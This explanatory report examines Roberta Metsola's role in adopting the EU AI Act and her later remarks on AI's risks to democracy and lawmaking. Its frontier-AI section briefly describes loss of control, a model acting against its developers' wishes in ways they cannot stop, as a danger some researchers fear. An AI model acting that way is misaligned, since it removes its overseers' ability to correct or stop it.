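# Roberta Metsola on the EU AI Act and the Risks of AI

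## Who is Roberta Metsola, and what part did she have in the AI Act?

Roberta Metsola is a Maltese centre-right politician who has been President of the European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union, since January 2022. During her first term, the Parliament negotiated and adopted the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. She presided over one of the two institutions that adopted the Act, spoke for that institution in public and signed the finished law, but she did not draft it or negotiate its terms. She has continued to talk about AI since then, mostly in short passages of speeches on other subjects.

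Metsola was born in Malta in 1979 and trained as a lawyer. She became a member of the European Parliament (MEP) for Malta's Nationalist Party in 2013, and sits with the European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, which is centre-right. Before she became President, she worked mainly on migration, civil liberties and the protection of journalists, according to EUalive's *Metsola bids for a historic third term as Parliament’s centrist pact frays* (2026). MEPs elected her First Vice-President in November 2020, and she became acting President when the Italian socialist President, David Sassoli, died on 11 January 2022. A week later she won the presidency with 458 of 690 votes (European Parliament, 2022). She won re-election in July 2024 with a larger majority, receiving 562 of 699 votes against 61 for Irene Montero of The Left, with 76 ballots blank or invalid (European Parliament,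 2024).

That second term ends in January 2027, and she wants a third. MEPs vote on 19 January, and if she wins she will be the first President since direct elections began in 1979 to serve three terms in a row. The EPP, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal group Renew Europe usually settle the outcome beforehand, as part of a wider deal on the EU's top jobs. This time the deal is in doubt. EUalive reported on 7 December 2026 that the socialists and liberals had broken off talks in late November, after the EPP passed a revision of environmental rules with votes from groups to its right. Euronews' *A third term for Metsola?* (2026) also described her re-election as uncertain. She needs votes from outside her own party in a secret ballot, which probably gives her a reason to keep her public statements near Parliament's political centre.

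### What the President does

MEPs choose a President at the start and middle of each five-year parliamentary term. Much of the job is procedural. Under Rule 22 of the September 2021 rules of procedure, the President opens and closes sittings, rules on whether amendments are admissible, calls speakers, puts matters to the vote and announces the results (European Parliament, 2021). The same rule lets the President speak in a debate only to sum up or to call speakers to order. To argue a case, the President has to leave the chair until that debate is over. The President therefore has less opportunity than almost anyone else in the chamber to argue for or against a bill.

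The President has more room to speak outside the chamber, where she represents the Parliament to governments, the other EU institutions and the public. The most important occasion for her views on AI is the European Council, the summit of EU heads of state or government. According to the European Parliament, the President opens the meeting by setting out the Parliament's views on the agenda and other subjects. The custom dates from the late 1980s (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2019). Drachenberg and Macsai (2024), who studied these speeches, note that the President is not a member of the European Council and does not normally stay for the whole meeting. Under the EU treaties, the summit "may" invite her to be heard but does not have to. Drachenberg and Macsai still think that national leaders now treat the President as a peer, citing the lively exchanges that follow the speech.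 They were writing for the Parliament's own research service, which is not a neutral judge of the Parliament's standing, but it is easy to accept their more practical observation that the speech lets a President raise subjects the leaders had not planned to discuss.

Metsola also signed the AI Act. The President of the Parliament and the President of the Council of the EU, the body of national ministers, both sign every law that their institutions adopt jointly. The text is final by then and the President cannot change it, so Metsola's signature reflects her office more than her opinion.

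### Who shaped the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws, and it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months before Metsola became President of the Parliament. In the Parliament, committees then work on the bill, and an MEP called a rapporteur steers it through and negotiates on the Parliament's behalf. The AI Act had two rapporteurs because two committees shared it. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D, represented the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew Europe, represented the committee on civil liberties. Neither belonged to Metsola's political group. The full Parliament votes on an amended version of the bill, which becomes its position in negotiations with the member states.

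In an interview just after her first election, Metsola said that she would stop voting on all political matters (Lory, *Roberta Metsola on abortion*, Euronews, 2022). If she kept to that, she did not vote on the AI Act at any stage either.

The best guide to interpreting her later statements comes from the same interview, in an answer about abortion. As an MEP, Metsola had consistently voted against abortion rights, which a majority of the Parliament supported, and reporters wanted to know which view she would now put forward. "My position is the European Parliament's position," she replied. Euronews (2022) reported that she promised to promote MEPs' decisions even when they went against her own convictions. At her first press conference, she gave an example from her time as a vice-president, when she had presented a resolution on Polish abortion law to the Polish senate. "I promoted it and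 presented it as the position of parliament," she said, according to MaltaToday's *Metsola grilled on abortion in presser*.

Metsola's praise for an AI law the Parliament has just adopted is therefore weak evidence of her own views, because her promise obliged her to promote the law whether she liked it or not. On abortion, outsiders could see that her own view differed from the Parliament's because her earlier votes were on record. When her statements on AI match the Parliament's position, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether she agrees with it or is keeping her promise. Her statements are better evidence of her views when she raises AI without having to, goes further than the Parliament has voted to go, or criticizes rules it passed.

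She often makes both kinds of statement in a single passage. In October 2025 she spoke to EU leaders the day after the Parliament had voted on a package to lighten companies' sustainability duties. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, reposted the speech as *(European) Parliament will deliver*. She told the leaders that for "a huge section" of the Parliament the compromise had not gone far enough, and that for others any change would have been too much. There she was reporting the Parliament's views. She then added that majorities are "always strongest from the centre out", a political judgement that the Parliament had not voted to have her deliver.

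### What the AI Act requires

The Act takes what its drafters called a risk-based approach, in which the requirements for an AI system depend on how much harm a particular use of it could do. The European Parliament's research briefing *Artificial intelligence act* presents the law as the first binding regulation in the world to cover AI across all sectors. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people in the EU use the output of their systems.

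The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans uses at the top level, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse as a result. The second level covers high-risk systems, which can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies may sell these only if they meet requirements such as those on testing and the quality of training data. One example is a system meant to influence how people vote, which the Parliament insisted on adding to the high-risk list, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024). The third level covers systems whose main danger is that people do not realise what they are dealing with. It includes deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial images, sound or video, and people must be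 told that the material is artificial. Everything else, such as spam filters, carries no new duties, though older laws such as the EU's data protection rules still apply. Vote-influencing systems and deepfakes both touch on elections, and the danger to democracy is the AI risk that Metsola has talked about most.

Sorting AI systems by their use works badly for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because one model can write a poem, sift job applications or draft a campaign leaflet. The Commission's 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT's release. The member states added provisions on systems with many purposes in December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023 with layered rules that explicitly covered generative AI. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models have duties on transparency and copyright, and must disclose information about the content they used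 for training. Developers of the most powerful models, which could pose what the Act calls a systemic risk, face stricter duties, while free and open-source models have some exemptions. An AI Office inside the Commission can investigate and enforce these rules.

The Parliament also lengthened the list of banned practices. It secured for citizens the right to complain about AI systems and the right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that affects their rights. When Metsola defends the Act as a protection for citizens, she is partly defending her own institution's amendments.

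The dates below come mainly from *Artificial intelligence act*, a page where the European Parliament's researchers tracked the bill from proposal to publication.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Proposal | European Commission |
| December 2022 | Common position of the member states | Council of the EU |
| June 2023 | Negotiating position | Parliament, in a full sitting |
| June to December 2023 | Negotiations, in five rounds | Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council |
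| 9 December 2023 | Provisional agreement | The same negotiators |
| 13 March 2024 | Adoption | Parliament, in a full sitting |
| 21 May 2024 | Final approval | Council of the EU |
| 13 June 2024 | Signature | Presidents of the Parliament and the Council |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the EU's Official Journal | EU institutions |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | Automatic, 20 days after publication |

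The legislators spread the Act's application over about two years after it entered into force, starting with the bans after six months. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act in its digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws.

### Where her words come from

AI is one of many subjects Metsola has to deal with. On Monday 9 November 2026 her official website, where the top item was the European Parliament's *Election of the President of Parliament* (2026), listed her engagements for the day. She was to receive the chairman of a Swedish bank, speak at an event for World Diabetes Day, receive the head of the British mission to the EU and address an assembly of parliamentarians from Europe, Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. With such a varied schedule she presumably relies on prepared texts, and a single sentence about AI in one of them may have had less thought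 behind it than later readers suppose.

The full speeches on that website are the most useful records because they show the context of each remark. Even these pages need some care, because the text at the top may not be her own words. The European Parliament's *EP President Metsola to EU leaders*, an address to the European Council, opens with a third-person summary saying that Europe must do more for its security, and the speech begins below it. Press releases need more care because they often give only extracts. The European Parliament's *Metsola at the European Council*, from its press service, arranges passages from her March 2024 summit speech under topic headings. The introduction credits her with the view that delivering on priorities is the best tool against disinformation, but without quotation marks, so the wording may be a press officer's.

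Recordings show what she actually said, which can differ from the text her staff prepared. They also include unscripted remarks. At the summit of March 2025, for example, the European Parliament (2025) scheduled her speech to the leaders for 11.00 and a press conference for about 11.45, with a live stream. Her answers to reporters are probably the closest the public gets to her own view, although she is still speaking as President when she gives them. Her social media posts are first-hand in the sense that they go out under her name, but they are very short, and a reader cannot tell whether she or an assistant wrote them.

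Journalists' reports vary more in reliability. A direct quotation in a reputable outlet is good evidence, and a paraphrase is weaker. Remarks from unnamed people, like the "sources close to Metsola" in coverage of her bid for a third term, show what her circle wants the public to hear.

Some speeches that carry Metsola's name were read out by someone else on her behalf. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *President of the European Parliament* (2024) explains that the President may delegate tasks to the Vice-Presidents. The text of such a speech reliably shows the position her office wanted to take that day, but it is less reliable as a guide to her own emphasis, because she was not there to depart from it or take questions. Joint declarations need similar caution because their wording has to be acceptable to everyone who signs.

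## What did she say as the Act went through the Parliament?

Metsola praised the AI Act after MEPs adopted their negotiating position in June 2023, after negotiators struck a deal with the member states that December, and again after the final vote in March 2024, as she had promised to do with the Parliament's decisions. She described the law in much the same way each time, although it changed in important ways between June and December.

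### The press conference of June 2023

MEPs debated the bill in Strasbourg on 13 June 2023. The chair opens the debate in Greek in the official record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), so a Vice-President was probably presiding and not Metsola. The next day MEPs adopted their negotiating position with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. They wanted more bans and a stricter way of deciding which systems count as high-risk, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) explained that week. One ban covered real-time facial recognition, which MEPs thought could lead to mass surveillance.

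Metsola and the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, met the press at half past one, straight after the vote, according to a Parliament notice that IEU Monitoring (2023) republished. MaltaToday's *EU takes world's first step in regulating AI* reports that she started by telling the journalists she had asked ChatGPT what to say. She also insisted that "emotions, will and judgement cannot be artificialized" and that these qualities belong to people. She called the Act "balanced and human-centred".

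One of the three points she then made was that lawmakers should welcome the technology. She said that innovation "opens up new possibilities" and that legislators needed to seize the opportunity, which meant "not being afraid of the future". The quotations come from *EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation*, a report in the investor relations trade magazine IR Impact.

Second, she said that AI needs "clear boundaries and limits", and that every advance in technology has to go together with fundamental rights and democratic values. According to Novinite's *MEPs approved the first set of Regulations on Risk Management* (2023), she called this the one thing on which Europe could not compromise. Taken literally, that puts rights ahead of innovation wherever they conflict. But coverage of the event includes no example from her of such a conflict, and the rest of her remarks treated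 the two as compatible.

The third point also comes from Novinite, a Bulgarian news agency, and is less clear. Metsola apparently said that legislators should rethink the laws they pass now that nearly anyone can use AI, because a new era had already begun. The Parliament offered interpretation in six languages at the press conference, but not in Bulgarian. Novinite's English text reads as though someone translated her remarks into Bulgarian and then back again, so the gist is probably right but the wording is not hers. For instance, it is unclear whether she described the new era as one in which people control AI or one in which the public watches lawmakers more closely.

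This is unfortunate, because the third point is the one most likely to reflect her own thinking. The first two followed the Parliament's line closely. Benifei told the same press conference that MEPs had tried to identify the risks "without overburdening creators and users of AI", which strikes much the same balance. In the third, Metsola suggested that MEPs should reconsider how they legislate more generally, though the vote concerned a single bill and nobody had asked her to go further.

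In the remarks that reporters printed, Metsola spoke only of managing "risk" and left it to the rapporteurs to describe specific dangers. Tudorache warned that GPT models could produce content telling children how to harm themselves. He also explained that MEPs had decided to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

She was much bolder about the Act's influence abroad. She said the Act would "no doubt be setting the global standard for years to come" and Europe would "continue to lead in AI legislation". On social media she wrote "We're making history", according to Malta Daily's *EU Parliament approves world first rules on AI* (2023). Others in the Parliament made the same prediction. Tudorache promised that the Act would "set the tone worldwide" in the press release for the vote, reproduced in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules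 for safe and transparent AI*. The Act was not yet law, because the Parliament still had to agree a text with the member states. Metsola hoped it would do so by the end of the year.

### The December deal

The talks began on the evening of the vote, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. They ended in the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. Negotiators had started the last round on the Wednesday, sat for 22 hours, stopped without a deal and resumed on the Friday morning. Manila Bulletin's *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law* (2023) reports that they faced no real deadline, but senior EU figures were desperate to finish before the new year.

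The Parliament gave way on the ban on real-time facial recognition in the negotiating position it had adopted in June. Under the deal, police could use the technology in public places with a judge's prior authorisation, for three purposes: searching for victims of crimes such as trafficking, preventing a specific terrorist threat, and finding people suspected of certain serious crimes (European Parliament, 2023). MEPs did better on the models behind chatbots. Germany, France and, to some degree, Italy preferred a code of conduct for the most powerful of these, according to ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023), but the negotiators kept binding duties.

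Metsola's part in the announcement was small. The Parliament quoted only Benifei and Tudorache in its press release on the deal. They also held the press conference, with Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, and the Spanish minister who had negotiated for the member states.

Two news reports give her reaction to the deal. JURIST's *EU reaches deal on world-first artificial intelligence rules* (2023) reports, without quoting her directly, that Metsola welcomed it as a pivotal moment for digital Europe and said that it set global standards. Anchorage Daily News' *EU reaches deal on landmark AI bill, racing ahead of US* (2023) quotes her calling the law "avant-garde" and "comprehensive" and again predicting a "global standard". It also quotes her as saying that this was "all about Europe taking the lead", and that Europe would do it responsibly and in its own way. That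 remark is almost identical to the one at the end of Novinite's report on her June press conference, and the newspaper does not mention where or when she made it. Either she repeated herself or a journalist reused an old quotation, so the remark is not reliable evidence of what she thought about the compromise.

Others criticised the compromise from opposite directions. Amnesty International said that the EU had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" and set "a devastating precedent globally". Like Metsola, Amnesty expected other countries to look to the Act, but this worried it. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, found the compromise "underwhelming". From the other side, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that speed had prevailed over quality, and more than 150 academics asked for exemptions for research and open-source projects.

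The critic closest to Metsola was Axel Voss, a German MEP from her own group, the EPP. He was not yet convinced that the deal would keep Europe competitive in AI, and told reporters, "Here we missed our chance."

### The final vote and the signature

MEPs adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions. This was 24 more votes in favour and 18 more against than in June 2023, and nearly half as many abstentions. The Parliament again quoted only the rapporteurs in its press release (European Parliament, 2024).

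DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) quotes part of Metsola's statement after the vote. She said the Act would let Europeans lead the world in digital innovation based on democratic values, because "Europe has the ability to set the tone worldwide and lead ...". Tudorache had promised to "set the tone worldwide" nine months earlier, and Novinite's account of Metsola's June remarks contains very similar wording. By March 2024 this was a stock phrase in the Parliament, so it is weaker evidence of a personal conviction.

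She also wrote a social media post, most of which the Maltese law firm Chetcuti Cauchi printed in CCMalta's *AI Act* (2024): "It means leadership, innovation & new avenues. But equally respect for fundamental rights." She added that AI was already part of daily life and would now be part of European law too. The firm wrongly calls the vote unanimous in its headline, but its version of the post is consistent with the one in ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law*. The Italian news agency reported that she was "proud" of an act that combined leadership, innovation and respect for rights. ANSA's quotation was probably translated into Italian and then back into English, so the law firm's wording is more reliable.

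The post makes two claims that readers can check against the Act's text, one about rights and one about innovation. Amnesty disputed the first, calling it "disappointing" that the EU had put the interests of industry and the police ahead of human rights. It had a strong case on policing, since MEPs had voted for a ban on real-time facial recognition and then accepted exceptions to it. Elsewhere the Parliament had obtained real protections, including a requirement to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Benifei, who was not neutral because he had negotiated the text, said after the vote that it reflected the Parliament's priorities "a great deal", which in his experience did not happen often. Metsola's word "equally" seems too generous for the rules on policing and fairer for the rest of the Act.

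Her claim about innovation drew objections too. The Five Star Movement was the only main Italian party that did not vote for the Act. It warned that the Act could create "entry barriers", widen divides and discourage European innovators. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called on the EU to support innovative companies and make it easier for them to raise capital.

Of these two objections, the Five Star Movement's is the stronger challenge to Metsola's claim. BusinessEurope was asking for something no safety regulation could deliver, so its complaint does little to show that the Act was badly written. The Five Star Movement's warning was about the Act itself and had some evidence behind it. A study for the Commission had estimated that compliance would cost a company of 50 people around €300,000, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies that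 had an obvious interest in publicising the figure. That is a serious sum for a small company. The Act does offer such companies some help, mainly through "sandboxes", in which they can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Sandboxes might reduce the cost, but they are weak grounds for predicting that Europe would lead the world in innovation.

Voss, an MEP from Metsola's group, had become a little warmer towards the Act by then. In To Vima's *The AI Act is an important step forward with many question marks*, he praised it as more flexible than many earlier EU digital laws, but thought the rush to finish before the European elections had left it with a rather vague text and an over-complicated system of governance. Metsola did not combine support with criticism in this way in March 2024, and the difference between their offices is enough to explain why.

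The March vote settled the political questions, but lawyers and linguists still had to check the text in all the official languages, and the member states had to approve it. Metsola and the President of the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to *EU AI Act is signed!* (2024), a summary by the law firm RPC. That was one day short of a year after her press conference in Strasbourg.

### What became of the "global standard"?

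Metsola's prediction of a global standard was her most testable claim about the Act in this period. After the March vote, Breton similarly declared that Europe was "NOW a global standard-setter in AI", which drew mixed reactions in the technology world, according to TNW's *EU finally adopts AI Act, marking a 'new era' for artificial intelligence* (2024).

The optimism rested largely on the EU's experience with data protection. After its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect, Microsoft and some other companies changed how they handled data even outside Europe. People in Brussels call this the "Brussels effect". It can happen because a company finds it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere, or because other governments copy the EU's law. Tudorache expected other governments to copy the Act. He said in December 2023 that legislators abroad often told him they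 were studying the EU's approach as they began to draft their own bills.

There were reasons from the start to doubt that the Act would set global norms. China's rules on generative AI had come into force in August 2023, before the EU had agreed a text, and senators in Washington were leaning towards a much lighter approach. In *The EU's new AI Act could have global impact* (2024), the London think tank Chatham House made a more careful forecast than Metsola's "no doubt". It accepted that being early is a significant advantage, but wrote that global influence was "by no means guaranteed", and pointed out that China had made inroads in setting technical standards as well as rules.

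Since then the EU has started to change the Act. Metsola suggested as early as October 2024 that Brussels might have got the law wrong (Schickler, 2024, *'Era of government stability is over,' says EU Parliament President*). By July 2025 businesses and a few member states were asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act's application, and a Bloomberg reporter pressed officials for a yes or no at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). The Commission proposed its digital omnibus four months later.

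The Parliament and the Council negotiated the changes in 2026, hoping to have them in force before August. The package would delay certain rules on high-risk systems and give companies more flexibility, according to a notice republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles. MEPs and the Council also wanted to add a ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*.

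None of this shows whether other countries have followed the EU, because a government could copy the Act's four levels of risk without its timetable, and a delay in Brussels would not change that. The revision casts more doubt on the last part of Metsola's prediction, that the Act would set the standard "for years to come". Less than two years after she signed it, the EU was rewriting some of the rules on high-risk systems before companies had to follow them.

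## What dangers does she see in AI?

Nearly all the dangers Metsola names from AI are dangers to democracy. She has linked the AI Act to the fight against election disinformation and warned MEPs not to let AI do their thinking. Her staff have also warned of lost trust in institutions. Most of these statements include only a sentence or two about AI. Her views on frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) are much harder to find, although EU leaders gave the subject a good deal of attention in autumn 2026.

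### Disinformation and the 2024 elections

Metsola spoke to the European Council on 21 March 2024, eight days after the final vote on the Act and 11 weeks before the European elections began. According to the European Parliament, she told the leaders that "actors hostile to the European project" were trying to push disinformation and propaganda in many member states. She said the election would be "a test of our systems".

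She mentioned the AI Act once, in a list of EU laws that also included the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and new laws on political advertising and media freedom. In the extracts that the Parliament published, she did not explain what the AI Act would do or claim that AI was making the disinformation worse. It is reasonable to infer from her mention of the Act that she saw AI as a danger, but she put more weight on social media and on the need to "engage better online". She ended by calling delivery on the EU's priorities "our best tool" against disinformation. The idea is that governments win people over by doing things they notice, and this advice does not depend on the existence of generative AI.

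The Act contains rules that bear on elections. It requires people to disclose deepfakes and developers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. People who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Systems meant to influence how people vote count as high-risk, so their developers must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for organising a campaign, fall outside this category.

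None of these duties applied in time for the elections. Europeans voted from 6 to 9 June 2024, a few days before Metsola signed the Act. Under the original timetable, the labelling rules and the duties for election systems would not apply until August 2026. When she told the leaders "we have" the AI Act, she could only have meant that the Parliament had passed it. The Digital Services Act was more useful that spring because it already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they posed to elections.

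Even if the AI Act had applied, it would probably have made only a modest difference to the problem she described. A foreign agency that fakes a candidate's voice has no reason to label the recording, and European regulators can't easily fine it. The developers' duty to mark AI output is harder to escape because it applies no matter who uses the tool. But people can often remove the marks, or run a freely downloadable model that doesn't add them. The Act is better suited to European parties and companies, which have money and a reputation to lose.

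### Verona and Geneva

Two longer texts from the months after the elections deal with AI and democracy. Metsola signed one with seven other people, and her staff wrote the other for a colleague to read out, so neither is a reliable guide to her own wording.

The joint text came from a meeting of the Speakers of the G7 parliaments in Verona on 6 September 2024, where Metsola also gave a speech. *G7 of Parliaments opens in Verona, Metsola extols Ukraine’s resilience* (De La Feld, 2024) quotes her on Ukraine, on security as a "leitmotif" of the discussions and on threats to democracy. It lists the risks of AI among the themes of the meeting but does not quote her on the subject. She may still have mentioned AI, since a news story of that length leaves out most of a speech.

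The G7 Speakers' Meeting's *Final Declaration* (2024) has a section on AI and cybersecurity. The Speakers wrote that AI was creating "new specific risks", both from fraudulent use and from effects that nobody had properly considered during development. They mentioned deepfakes and agreed that parliaments must counter attempts to manipulate information in order to interfere with institutions, damage the reputation of public officials or influence elections.

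The Speakers wanted parliaments themselves to use AI to explain policies to all groups of society "in a targeted manner". This is uncomfortably close to what they feared from others, since a hostile campaign also uses AI to fit its message to each audience. A parliament would presumably send accurate messages under its own name, but the Speakers did not state that condition.

The Speakers noted that some of them, whom they did not name, could not associate themselves with political statements because of their constitutional position, so some may not have supported every section. Nothing obvious about Metsola's office would have stopped her from supporting the section on AI, and the Parliament had already taken similar positions.

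Metsola's cabinet of advisers wrote a speech for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments. Vice-President Nicolae Ştefănuţă, a Romanian MEP, was to deliver it for her in Geneva on 16 October 2024. The text, the European Parliament's *Harnessing Science, Technology, and Innovation for a Peaceful and Sustainable Future* (2024), is a draft, so he may have changed it on the day.

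In its only sentence on the dangers to democracy, the cabinet wrote that AI can contribute to a "massive spread of disinformation", to foreign interference and manipulation, to fakes, and to inflammatory content that leads to radicalisation and "erosion of trust in democratic institutions". It did not explain how. The usual explanation is that AI makes false material cheap to produce in large amounts and in any language. AI can also undermine trust in true material, because once people know that a recording may be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one.

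The cabinet spent much longer on the benefits. They expected AI to improve healthcare, transport and energy, and to give earlier warning of natural disasters. They even hoped it could detect signs of instability before violence broke out.

The cabinet also wrote that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs around the world and 60% in advanced economies, citing only "studies". The numbers match an estimate the International Monetary Fund published in January 2024. The IMF was counting jobs that AI could change for better or worse, and thought about half of the affected jobs in advanced economies might benefit. The cabinet used the numbers mainly as a reason to compete, not as a warning, and its next point was that the EU had to stay at the forefront of the technology.

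In the most ambitious part of the draft, the cabinet called a global agreement on common standards for the responsible use of AI "essential" and wrote that the EU was aiming for one. The cabinet wanted the agreement to rest on transparency and accountability, prevent harm to individuals and avoid inequalities. It welcomed the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members had adopted the month before.

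A global agreement differs from what Metsola had in mind in June 2023, when she predicted that the EU's own law would set the global standard. An agreement would place some commitments on other governments, but the EU would have to negotiate the terms with countries that want much lighter or quite different rules.

The cabinet also praised the Act for striking "the right balance between innovation and safety", but Metsola suggested that same month that Brussels might have got the law wrong. This is a good reason to read the Geneva draft as her institution's position rather than her personal assessment.

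### AI in the Parliament's own work

Metsola has been more specific about a danger much closer to her job, the use of AI in lawmaking. On 4 November 2026 she spoke at an event in the Parliament about how the institution uses AI. Politico Europe reported her remarks, and two other outlets retold its story, in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026). Both paraphrase her, and their agreement adds little confirmation because they share one source.

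According to Stanciuc, Metsola told MEPs that an amendment written by AI is no substitute for debating it with other members, and that they must still use their own judgement on hard questions after AI has done the legal research. Elected members remain responsible for every decision. She also wanted people to know when lawmakers had used AI, so that voters could hold them to account. Kitson adds that Metsola accepts that AI can help draft amendments. If so, the headline on that article is too strong, because she objected to MEPs letting AI replace argument and thought.

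Officials held the event because they were worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cited laws that do not exist. Chatbots can invent such references because they produce text that looks plausible, whether or not the laws it cites are real.

Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general and most senior official, gave the example of an MEP who received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The tool presumably produced the advice in seconds, but the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. If this happens often, the lawyers will have less time for real legal problems, even if they catch every mistake. Chiocchetti concluded that MEPs must continue to draft and review laws themselves, though he thought AI could help staff sort through thousands of amendments.

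Since 2024, the Parliament's staff have had to label work they produced with AI, but MEPs do not have to disclose that AI helped them write an amendment, a question or a speech. Officials can therefore only guess how many amendments come from a chatbot, unless the author admits it or the text contains an obvious error.

Chiocchetti said the administration would soon present the Parliament's leadership with new guidelines that would require people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work before it goes out. But guidelines might not be enough to bind MEPs. The Parliament may first have to amend its rules of procedure, which would involve its constitutional affairs committee and require the consent of MEPs themselves.

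The administration is also building a platform for MEPs' sensitive work, the EPGenAI Hub, which runs on the Parliament's own systems. It will offer models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commercial chatbots will stay available for less sensitive tasks. The platform should reduce the risk of leaks, but its models can still describe laws that don't exist.

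Disclosure has a similar weakness. A label would not correct a false citation, though the Parliament's lawyers would know to check the text closely and voters would get some idea of how their MEP works. If most MEPs come to use AI for most of their drafting, a label on every amendment will be of little use. Of the planned principles, only checking the work deals directly with the errors Chiocchetti described. Metsola's case for disclosure is about accountability, where it is stronger, because voters can't object to how an MEP uses AI if they never find out about it.

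These remarks are probably better evidence of her own view than her praise for the Act is. She had already made the point about judgement at her press conference in June 2023, and she was now asking MEPs for more openness than their rules required. But she doesn't call for a binding rule in either account. She may have preferred to leave that to the committee, particularly as she needs MEPs' votes in January.

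Her views were also close to those of the majority. On 12 November MEPs adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. They agreed that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Like Metsola, they accepted that AI could support lawmaking. Parliament adopted this position eight days after her speech, so she was not simply promoting an existing decision, although she may well have known what was coming.

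### Frontier AI

All the dangers described so far come from people who use AI dishonestly or rely on it too much. Some researchers and politicians worry more about what the most capable models could do. A model might act against its developers' wishes in ways they could not stop, which researchers call loss of control. Or it might help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Those who take these dangers seriously often want companies to develop frontier AI more slowly, so that safety research and regulation have time to catch up.

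Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up this idea on 16 September 2026 in her annual State of the Union address to MEPs. She called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her position is easier for a European leader to take than for an American one, because the leading frontier companies are American, and if they slowed down, their European competitors would have a chance to catch up.

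In August, in *Europe represents an opportunity for our children*, Metsola (2026) told an audience in Rimini that Europe must compete in AI while preserving its humanity. She did not mention slowing down, but wanting Europe to compete is compatible with wanting the whole field to move more carefully. She gave the speech a month before von der Leyen's proposal, so it can't show how she received it, and she may have responded since.

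Metsola could talk about the gravest risks of AI without exceeding her role as president, because MEPs have already raised them. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that several MEPs compared the potential risks of AI with those of nuclear weapons in a debate in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who had steered the changes to the AI Act through the Parliament, argued that Europe had to talk to countries it disagreed with, including China. MEPs broadly supported international cooperation but disagreed about how far governments should regulate AI and how much responsibility its developers should bear. In the resolution of 12 November, they also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, as The Brussels Times reported. Metsola promised in 2022 to put forward the Parliament's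 decisions, so she could repeat that call to any audience.

An obvious opportunity came the next day, when EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. António Costa, the President of the European Council, had announced that they would discuss competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on governing AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). He invited two outside speakers with very different concerns: Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate well known for his warnings about AI. Hinton was due to join the discussion on safety, cybersecurity, employment and wider effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026).

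The leaders still put competitiveness first. In *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, Stanciuc (2026) described an agenda of funding, red tape and guardrails, and reported that an argument over the next EU budget was holding up a plan for large AI data centres. Afterwards von der Leyen talked about building seven of these "gigafactories" with around €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and promised the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. Xinhua reported no agreement to pace frontier AI, although von der Leyen had asked for it two months earlier.

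News searches found no remark by Metsola in Dublin, but this is weak evidence about what she thinks. The European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) lists the summit as informal, so she may not have given her usual opening speech. Reporters could also have ignored a short statement or one that appeared only on the Parliament's website.

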